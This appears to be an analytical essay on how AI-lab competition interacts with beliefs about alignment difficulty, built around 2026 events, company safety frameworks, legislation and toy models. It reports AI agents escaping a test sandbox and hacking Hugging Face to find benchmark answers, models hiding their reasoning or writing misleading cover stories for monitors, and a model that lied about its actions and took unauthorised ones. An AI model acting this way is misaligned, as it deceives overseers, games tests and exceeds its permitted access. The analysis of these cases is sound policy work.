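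The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island gets too much blame for the decline of American nuclear power. Utilities had already cancelled dozens of reactors as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than forecast, and they placed their last orders of that era in 1978. France opened dozens of reactors in the 1980s despite the accident. American utilities could also police each other cooperatively more easily because they were mostly local monopolies, so a careful one didn't lose customers to a careless one. AI companies would find this harder because they compete for customers.

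Airlines compete, but common rules have still made flying very safe. In 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. It was hard to blame either airline alone because air traffic controllers were not monitoring that airspace. Congress then paid for better air traffic control, and in 1958, after further collisions, it created a federal agency to run the system.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a less encouraging case. After one crashed in Indonesia in 2018, killing 189 people, the model stayed in service, and much of the early suspicion fell on the airline, which had a poor safety record. The second crash, in March 2019, killed 157 people and involved Ethiopian Airlines, which had a good reputation. Regulators around the world grounded the model within days, with the American regulator among the last to act. This roughly matches the calculation above, in which a second failure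 at a more trusted company changes beliefs far more than the first. Boeing had rushed the design to match a new Airbus model, so decades of strict regulation had not stopped competition from affecting safety.

These are favourable tests, since both industries are famous for their safety rules and their accidents were easy to see and count. In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, says that people tolerate significant failures of AI but not airliner crashes.

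### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack, in an environment meant to cut them off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark and going to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR later found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that some 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The damage was small, and OpenAI's own customers lost no data.

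The public learned of this partly because the agents attacked another company. If they had found the answers on one of OpenAI's own servers, OpenAI could much more easily have said nothing. The intrusion reached Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on the 20th and announced the incident on the 21st. Hugging Face had already detected, stopped and disclosed the attack in the week before OpenAI's announcement.

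Observers had grounds to blame OpenAI in particular. It had deliberately run the test without the safeguards it uses in products, and its monitoring did not cover all internal runs that used tools. In late September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

But other companies' agents had misbehaved in similar ways. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. In late July Anthropic reported two of its own, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic both traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success and can teach it to cheat. The tendency to cheat therefore looks common across companies, but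 the way OpenAI set up its tests probably contributed to the scale of the Hugging Face break-in.

People also drew different lessons from the incident. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, took it as proof that AI safety needs open collaboration and broad access to AI for defenders. Someone who accepts Delangue's reading may see AI as more dangerous than they did before and still not want anyone to slow down.

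### The pauses in training

OpenAI first responded by quickly stopping its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let each kind of work resume once it was secure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

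OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as whatever it monitored. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added slightly more computing overhead than that, and their successors add far less.

Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. Nolan writes that each of the two companies now seemed to be trying to look more attentive to safety than the other, without slowing down so much that it lost customers.

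The pauses are the best evidence from 2026 that a visible failure can make developers slow down. They came soon after the incidents and affected the systems that had failed, and both companies gave up research time. But they were short and partial. The two-week pause applied to only one stage of training. OpenAI would not tell Reuters when the slowdown had begun, so outsiders can't easily check what the company gave up. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

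The incident was only one of OpenAI's reasons. On 7 August the company had decided that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading company had publicly slowed a model because of such concerns. OpenAI intended to release the model eventually.

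### The call for pacing

In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatories at the published count. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow AI development across the whole frontier, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google DeepMind.

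Their stated reason was that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". This describes the region of the earlier games where racing and pausing are both stable. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally. The pauses later that summer are a partial exception, since both companies stopped some training before there was any agreement.

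Nolan says the rogue agents prompted the statement, but the signatories warned of a different danger, that companies might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. On 4 June, more than a month before the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic had also called for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The incident strengthened a worry that was already spreading among the people building the systems.

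#### Amodei's change of mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (12 September 2026) wrote that risk prevention would no longer be enough unless companies also slowed the growth of capabilities. He gave two reasons: recursive self-improvement, which he said had been making AI advance drastically faster since roughly that summer, and the Hugging Face incident. He argued that a swarm of equally misaligned but more capable agents could do catastrophic damage, and that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. He asked every frontier company to behave as if the incident had happened to it, in effect asking them all to treat it as a general problem.

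Amodei also explained why he had seen little point in a pause in 2023. Models at that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so researchers would have had little to study during one. By 2026, he said, models had become an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

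This part of his argument is about how much a delay achieves, and it would hold even if his view of alignment difficulty had not changed since 2023. The argument fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which faster safety research makes pacing more attractive to firms, and it suggests that a pause can come too early to help. Critics could reply that companies that were slow to build monitoring in 2023 had plenty of useful work to do, and that some of it would have helped in July 2026.

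Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need the government's help.

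#### Support and suspicion

Three of Amodei's main rivals backed him within days. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. He added that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before dealing with safety. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis, by then Google DeepMind's chairman, saw the essay as the "right path forward" and linked it to his own July proposal for a standards body that would test models and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

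Endorsements like these require little sacrifice. None of the three accepted a limit on speed, and a company that admits evaluators can still move as fast as before. Evaluators would still matter if they could later reassure rivals by confirming that a company had slowed down.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that they would provide it. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, but compares evaluators without government backing to the accountants who failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron. The evaluators would earn far less than the people they were watching and might hope to join them, and Anthropic could withdraw their access. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have legal authority. This matters for the last step of the chain, because an audit changes the incentive to race only if somebody can act on a bad result.

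### Washington and Beijing

Federal rules for AI were under discussion before the incident. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the first week of June, when the White House issued an executive order on AI innovation and security, two members of Congress circulated a bipartisan draft law, and OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal framework. The incident may have sped up this work or made the proposed rules stricter.

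#### The incident hotline

On 25 September, at the end of a state visit by China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, even though President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI taking control as a hoax. They also agreed to hold talks on risks and benefits, with the next round due in November. The American version of the agreement, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to "SI incidents" because Trump had decided to rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Xi said that people must always keep AI under control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

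A hotline could let one state learn of a failure in the other and reduce the chance that either mistakes an accident for an attack. But the agreement left out most of what the hotline would need to work. According to the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, neither government had explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would operate or which agencies would use it. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had proposed the hotline in talks the weekend before.

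Trump told reporters at the same time that the United States would not slow down. He said he preferred not to work more closely with China on AI because America was so far ahead, and that he and Xi had spent little time on the subject. Those remarks gave Chinese officials better evidence than the hotline did of whether the Americans would hold back. The agreement shows that both governments saw enough risk to want a line of communication, which requires very little of them.

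#### The White House accord

Four days later, on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four layers of control are a company's own safeguards, an internal team that checks whether they work, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the auditors' reports and ensures the company fixes what they find. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord has no legal weight, and describes it as an attempt to sidestep new government rules.

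This was a change for an administration that had regarded outside evaluators with suspicion. It was a smaller change for the companies, which were already taking some of the measures or had promised to, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The signatories set no penalties and no limit on the speed of development, so the accord left the incentive to hurry unchanged, as in Gan's model. A company also could not learn from audits of safeguards whether its rival had slowed down. Amodei called the accord "a start", and the signatories left room for later legislation by writing that "it may make sense to codify" the steps.

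Trump still saw the technology as a contest with a single winner. That day he also said there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

#### The bills in Congress

By 4 December members of Congress had made three stronger proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

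| Proposal | What it would add | Effect on a developer that wants to race |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | It could still lose the right to release a model that the government judged dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | It could not release an advanced model until the government agreed |
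| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | It might have to slow down, and would pay for more of the harm it caused |

Of the proposed rules, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to making safety failures change how companies compete, because it could make speed itself unlawful and failures expensive. It has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would not have started until the middle of 2028. Amodei estimated that a swarm capable of taking over the internet would arrive 6 to 12 months after September 2026. If he is roughly right, those measures, the strictest proposed, would start more than nine months after the danger they are meant to prevent.

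### What the companies did after September

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, about a month after announcing that it had paused part of its work on the model. It added two more GPT-6 models later that month, a pace that *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) calls "breakneck". News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

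Internal tests had found that GPT-6.1 Astra misrepresented its own actions more often than earlier models and did things that users had not authorised. Dropping it was a sacrifice, because OpenAI had expected it to be much better at working without human help. But a model that deceives its users is also a bad product, so the decision is weaker evidence that the company would make sacrifices that customers would never notice. OpenAI planned to train the same base model further for later versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. By 17 November the research group Epoch AI had published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, so cancelling one version had delayed OpenAI by weeks, or at most a couple of months.

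Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI's cancellation became public. It had released Claude Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September, and on 9 November it released Fable 5.2 alongside a more capable model, Mythos 5.2. The gap between Fable models shrank from about three months to about two while Amodei was arguing for slower frontier development. Two gaps are too few to establish a trend, and the version numbers suggest that the improvements were modest.

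The improvement was large on at least one measure. The Remote Labor Index counts how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project at least as well as a professional. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, against about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, which was two months older. The best agent scored 2.5% when researchers introduced the index in October 2025.

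| Period in 2026 | Signs of restraint | Signs of speed |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | OpenAI still intends to release Astra |
| September | Company heads endorse pacing, six companies sign the accord, OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI releases three GPT-6 models, Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5 |
| October and November | Anthropic begins working with embedded evaluators | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Epoch AI tests GPT-6.2 Astra |

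The evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. In October the company reported that its internal capability index had risen without a significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In an interview published by The News International on 29 November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed faster Gemini releases to AI's help in building its successors. Hassabis had praised Amodei's essay ten weeks earlier.

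On the day of the accord in late September, OpenAI launched a range of products designed to make AI more independent (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding.

The companies may still have heeded their own warnings. The autumn models might have come sooner without the summer's pauses, but nobody can observe the schedule the companies would otherwise have kept. A developer can also become more careful without slowing down, for example by monitoring more of its training. In 2026 developers' caution seems to have changed more than their speed. Still, the summer's alarm did not produce a visible slowdown in releases by November.

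### How much the incident explains

The incident's effect is hard to isolate because capabilities were growing quickly in the same months. OpenAI's slowdown followed both the break-in and the discovery of how well Astra could hack, and Amodei gave recursive self-improvement as a separate reason for pacing. A more capable model with the same flaws is more dangerous even if alignment is only as hard as people had thought, so part of the change in perceived risk in 2026 probably came from growing capabilities rather than from new beliefs about alignment difficulty. The break-in was also evidence about how hard alignment is, because hundreds of a leading developer's agents had acted together against its intentions, but it would have worried people less if the agents had been poor hackers.

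Stock market listings gave OpenAI and Anthropic reasons to look careful, because investors dislike scandals and lawsuits, and reasons to hurry, because investors pay for growth. OpenAI put off its listing, and Altman said the company first wanted to be able to "make confident safety decisions". The delay may be a costly sign of concern, but OpenAI was also seeking $30 billion privately at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so it had another way to raise money. Anthropic went ahead with its listing, which Karpf takes as evidence that Amodei's worry comes second to his commercial aims.

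Karpf also observes that Anthropic was winning when Amodei proposed to slow down, and that each of his proposals would benefit the company. A leading company does have less to lose from a slowdown that keeps competitors in the same order. But this doesn't explain Altman's and Musk's support well, since a company that is behind should dislike an agreement that keeps it there, unless it expects the agreement to have no effect. Trump, by contrast, argued that a country so far ahead had no reason to slow down or share.

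Politics explains more of the government's behaviour than of the companies'. The accord came five weeks before the November elections, and Eastland cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who favour stricter limits on AI. If the hacks helped turn voters against unregulated AI, electoral pressure was one way the hacks influenced the government, not a separate explanation. But some of the hostility to AI had other sources, such as data centres in people's neighbourhoods, and would probably have affected the campaign even without a break-in.

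Companies may also have offered voluntary measures to avoid stricter mandatory ones. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI for the week of the accord. This motive fits the accord well, because the signatories got credit for safety without accepting any new obligation. It fits Amodei's essays less well, because in November he asked for a law with speed limits, which is harsher than anything the administration was considering, though he still thought stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable.

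The incidents themselves are the most convincing explanation for the July and August pauses, because the companies stopped the kinds of work that had gone wrong. Faster capability growth better explains the employees' statement, and the elections and the wish to avoid regulation better explain the accord. Within about ten weeks of the break-in, beliefs had changed among company heads and, to a lesser degree, in both governments. But by early December neither government had adopted a rule that made racing less profitable, so a developer that wanted to slow down still had to rely on its rivals to do the same.

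## How competition changes beliefs about difficulty and the tax itself

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each written safety rules under which their caution can depend on what rivals do. Competition also affects what evidence about alignment people see, how they interpret it, and how much time researchers have to reduce the alignment tax. A race can therefore weaken the restraint that developers would otherwise show if alignment were hard.

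### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The three companies set out their rules in safety frameworks, which are voluntary policies that list dangerous capabilities and the precautions each company will take once its models have them. Anthropic's framework has changed the most. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy's early versions committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

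Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, explains that the company faced a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others kept going, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also makes some commitments that depend on competitors and cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

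OpenAI introduced its clause in April 2025, in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". The company would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026. But OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking.

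Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) states that some precautions would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Google has removed an earlier warning that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. But rivals still affect its decisions about misuse, because Google may judge that releasing a model adds little risk if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public.

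| Company | If this happens | The company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It has a clear lead in highly capable models | It will delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Anthropic | All competitors with such models can make that argument | It will match or exceed their risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
| Anthropic | A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay |
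| OpenAI | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It may adjust its requirements, subject to the four conditions |
| Google | Similarly capable public models have few safeguards | It may count the added misuse risk of its own release as low |

Anthropic's two promises to delay don't cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless. That is the situation in which a developer has the most reason to be less cautious. The company writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but rivals can't rely on that as they could on a promise. Anthropic also concedes that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether a commitment applies.

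Google's reasoning makes sense for a single release, because a second model with the same weakness adds little danger if anyone can already use the first. But each such release makes the next company's release look harmless. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival would keep two companies with the same rule from lowering each other's standards, but a third company without such a rule could still lower the standard for both.

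One Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its word. A conditional promise can still be useful, since in a trust dilemma each side wants to pause if the other does. A company that will pause whatever its rivals do gives them no extra reason to join it. But Anthropic promises to match its competitors only if all of them are careful, so one careless company releases it from that promise.

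### Motivated belief and the selection of optimists

An executive who concludes that alignment is very hard may have to cancel a launch and watch a rival take the lead. Concluding that it is manageable lets the company carry on, so this is the more convenient view when the evidence is ambiguous. The closer the race, the more the company stands to lose by deciding that alignment is very hard. These incentives can bias a company's judgement even if everyone in it is honest.

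Several Anthropic and OpenAI employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story from 24 November. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. The story drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. These models were reportedly far more powerful than the public ones and very difficult to control in internal tests, and some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading "cover story" versions of it for human monitors. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

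OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements, published six days earlier in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". It said it had already delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security. The sources are anonymous, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Their account is good evidence of a dispute inside the companies, but weaker evidence that the executives are wrong.

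Competition can also favour optimists without changing anyone's mind. Suppose the true risk is 20%, and five companies each make an honest estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10% and 30%. The lowest estimate will average about 13%. If the company with that estimate moves fastest and the others match its speed, the industry behaves as if the risk were 13%. With ten companies, the lowest estimate would average about 12%.

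The most worried people at a company may leave. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, before any of his shares had vested. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would force companies to cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI. In the games described earlier, such beliefs about rivals mattered just as much as beliefs about alignment.

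Other evidence counts against the idea that optimists rise to the top. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher named Marks as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. If the people in charge are this worried, competition is affecting their choices more than their beliefs. However, senior researchers and the executives that Mills's sources complain about may be different people, and it is much easier for an executive to voice concern than to slow down.

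### Secrecy and the dismissals at OpenAI

A close race gives companies more reason to keep secrets, including some that are evidence about alignment. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to share its full risk reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. It now promises the full reports to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a minimally redacted version, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. Anthropic later gave METR's evaluators access similar to its employees' but excluded model architectures (the internal designs of its models), according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story.

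A model's architecture affects how easily people can oversee it. Current reasoning models write out many of their intermediate steps, and monitors can check these for signs of cheating. A model that did more of its thinking internally might be more capable but would be harder to monitor. Whether a company is building such a model is therefore a commercial secret, but people need to know it to judge the danger.

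Amid this conflict, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in autumn 2026. Balesni had helped write a proposal that companies agree not to pursue designs that prevent people from seeing a model's written reasoning. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". OpenAI then began a leak investigation. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher working on the METR inquiry, as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

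OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for violating clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full, the company said it had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It also agreed with the researchers that keeping models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry, and said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors.

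The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they received no written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, but he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* that "talking to METR was my job". Korbak and Balesni say the company also cited their use of disappearing messages on Signal, a messaging app. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal for this purpose, but that this was not the only reason it fired them. Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem.

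Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the investigation found. Even if OpenAI is right that it enforced an ordinary confidentiality rule, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking. Korbak says former colleagues told him they were afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns, while OpenAI says its staff debate safety every day. If employees do become more reluctant to talk, outsiders will hear less about difficult alignment problems, and alignment may look easier to governments and rival companies.

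### Politics centred on winning

Governments can also act as though alignment were easier while the evidence grows more worrying. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei writes that concern about AI risk peaked in 2023 and 2024, when some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent and called for extreme measures without enough evidence. He says this led to a backlash and made the issue more polarized. As of 2025 and 2026, he writes, "AI opportunity, not AI risk, is driving many political decisions", even though the world is considerably closer to real danger than in 2023.

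Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the American government's AI Action Plan had "Winning the Race" in its title and called it imperative for the United States and its allies to win. Axios judged in *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (February 2026) that the dangers of AI barely registered in the White House or Congress.

Amodei blames the swing mainly on the way people had argued for caution. Competition is another likely cause, because a government that has told its voters it must win has little reason to look for evidence that winning could be a disaster. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from the timing of the swing how much each contributed. Many officials may also have had no view about how hard alignment is, and a government that ignores the question will act much like one that thinks alignment is easy. The incidents of summer 2026 brought safety back into politics,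 but in September Trump was still describing AI as a race with a single winner.

### How haste can raise the alignment tax

Researchers need time to reduce the alignment tax. Suppose a safety measure reduces performance by 24% when a new kind of model appears, and this loss halves with every three months of research. For the same model and the same alignment problem, a developer that waits nine months before release faces a tax of 3%, while one that waits two months faces a tax of 15%. In the earlier game with *k* at 3, a developer accepts a tax of up to about 12%, so the slower developer would use the measure and the faster one would skip it.

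A race can also undermine methods that had little or no alignment tax. Joshua Saxe, a former AI security lead at Meta, told the Wall Street Journal that models' written reasoning was a "happy coincidence" worth keeping. If rivals gain an advantage from models that write down less of their reasoning, a company that insists on readable reasoning falls behind, and the method starts to carry an alignment tax. Pachocki has worried publicly about starting an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor.

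Safety research also competes for money and computing power. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher to help align stronger systems. It disbanded the team responsible in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that the team never received the 20% of computing power the company had promised it.

Supporters of racing reply that AI progress speeds up alignment research. They argue that stronger systems give researchers more to study, as Amodei said of 2026's models, and can also do some of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out both arguments but conclude that racing would make safety research less likely to succeed. Recent experience gives the reply some support. Anthropic made its classifiers far cheaper to run during a year of intense competition, and OpenAI now uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of its training environments.

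In the example, if AI assistance made the tax halve every month instead of every three months, a developer with two months before release would get it down to 6% and use the measure. But the same assistance speeds up capabilities work. If it shortened the time before release by the same factor, from two months to 20 days, the tax would be 15% again. Racing therefore lowers the tax only if AI speeds up safety research more than it speeds up the next release.

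AI help may also be least reliable when alignment is hard. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI can automate research, AI systems may produce much of the evidence about their own safety and may be able to manipulate it. Misaligned assistants could then make the problem look easier than it is and make methods with a low alignment tax look more effective than they are.

### The feedback loop in two equations

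These return links can make the effect of new evidence larger than it first appears. Let *R* be race intensity, from 0 for a standstill to 1 for a flat-out race. Let *B* be perceived difficulty, from 0 for trivial to 1 for impossible, and let *b* be what developers would believe from the evidence if nobody were racing. A simple version of the loop is

$$R = 1 - 0.8B, \qquad B = b - 0.5R$$

In the first equation, a belief that alignment is harder slows the race. In the second, a faster race makes alignment look easier than the evidence suggests. Putting the second equation into the first gives

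$$R = \frac{1 - 0.8b}{0.6}$$

| Evidence, *b* | Race intensity, *R* | Perceived difficulty, *B* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

Suppose a worrying experiment raises *b* from 0.75 to 0.90. This directly cuts race intensity by 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. The slower race reduces the pressure to think wishfully or keep secrets, so perceived difficulty rises by another 0.06, which cuts race intensity by a further 0.048. Each further cut is 40% as large as the one before, so the total reduction is 0.20. Someone who ignored the feedback would underestimate the effect of the evidence by two-fifths.

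These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how strong either link is, and the second might have the opposite sign. Fast development contributed to the incidents that frightened people in 2026, so a race can also produce evidence that alignment is hard. If racing raised perceived difficulty by as much as it lowers it here, so that *B* = *b* + 0.5*R*, the same experiment would reduce race intensity by only about 0.09, because the slower race would produce fewer warnings, which would partly offset the initial alarm.

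A stronger loop can have two stable outcomes. Suppose that *B* still equals *b* − 0.5*R*, but developers react to perceived difficulty only within a narrow range, where they react sharply. They race at full speed (*R* = 1) when *B* is 0.4 or less and slow to *R* = 0.2 when *B* is 0.6 or more. Between those points, *R* falls linearly.

With *b* at 0.80, racing at full speed keeps perceived difficulty at 0.30, low enough for everyone to keep racing. If developers are already going slowly, perceived difficulty is 0.70, high enough for them to stay slow, so the same evidence supports both outcomes. There is also a balance point at an *R* of 0.6, but it is unstable, because a slightly faster race makes alignment look easier and speeds up further, while a slightly slower one keeps slowing. The two stable outcomes arise here because racing changes what developers believe about the technology, rather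 than because each developer is unsure what its rival will do, as in the games described earlier.

When *b* is between 0.70 and 0.90, an industry can either race or slow down. An industry that is already racing slows down only if the evidence raises *b* above 0.90, and once it has slowed, it resumes racing only if *b* falls below 0.70.

Suppose an incident temporarily raises *b* from 0.80 to 0.95 while the race is at full speed. In the first round of reactions, *R* falls to 0.8. If the alarm then fades and *b* returns to 0.80, *B* falls back to 0.4 and the race returns to full speed. If the alarm lasts for a second round, *R* falls to 0.4, below the unstable balance point. The race then slows further to 0.2 and stays there, even after *b* returns to 0.80.

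## Whether difficulty can vary while competition is held fixed

Many arguments about AI risk rely on some version of the claim that risk would be higher if alignment were harder and the race were the same. But developers respond to what they learn about alignment, so a harder problem would often change the race too. A critic could therefore object that the claim is contradictory, ambiguous, or useless for decisions. The claim is not contradictory, but the other two objections are partly right. How far they are right depends mainly on whether developers can see that alignment is hard.

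### Why the comparison is not contradictory

Alignment could be harder without the race changing. Researchers might never run the experiment that would reveal the difficulty, or the prize for winning might grow along with the danger. The sentence therefore does not contradict itself.

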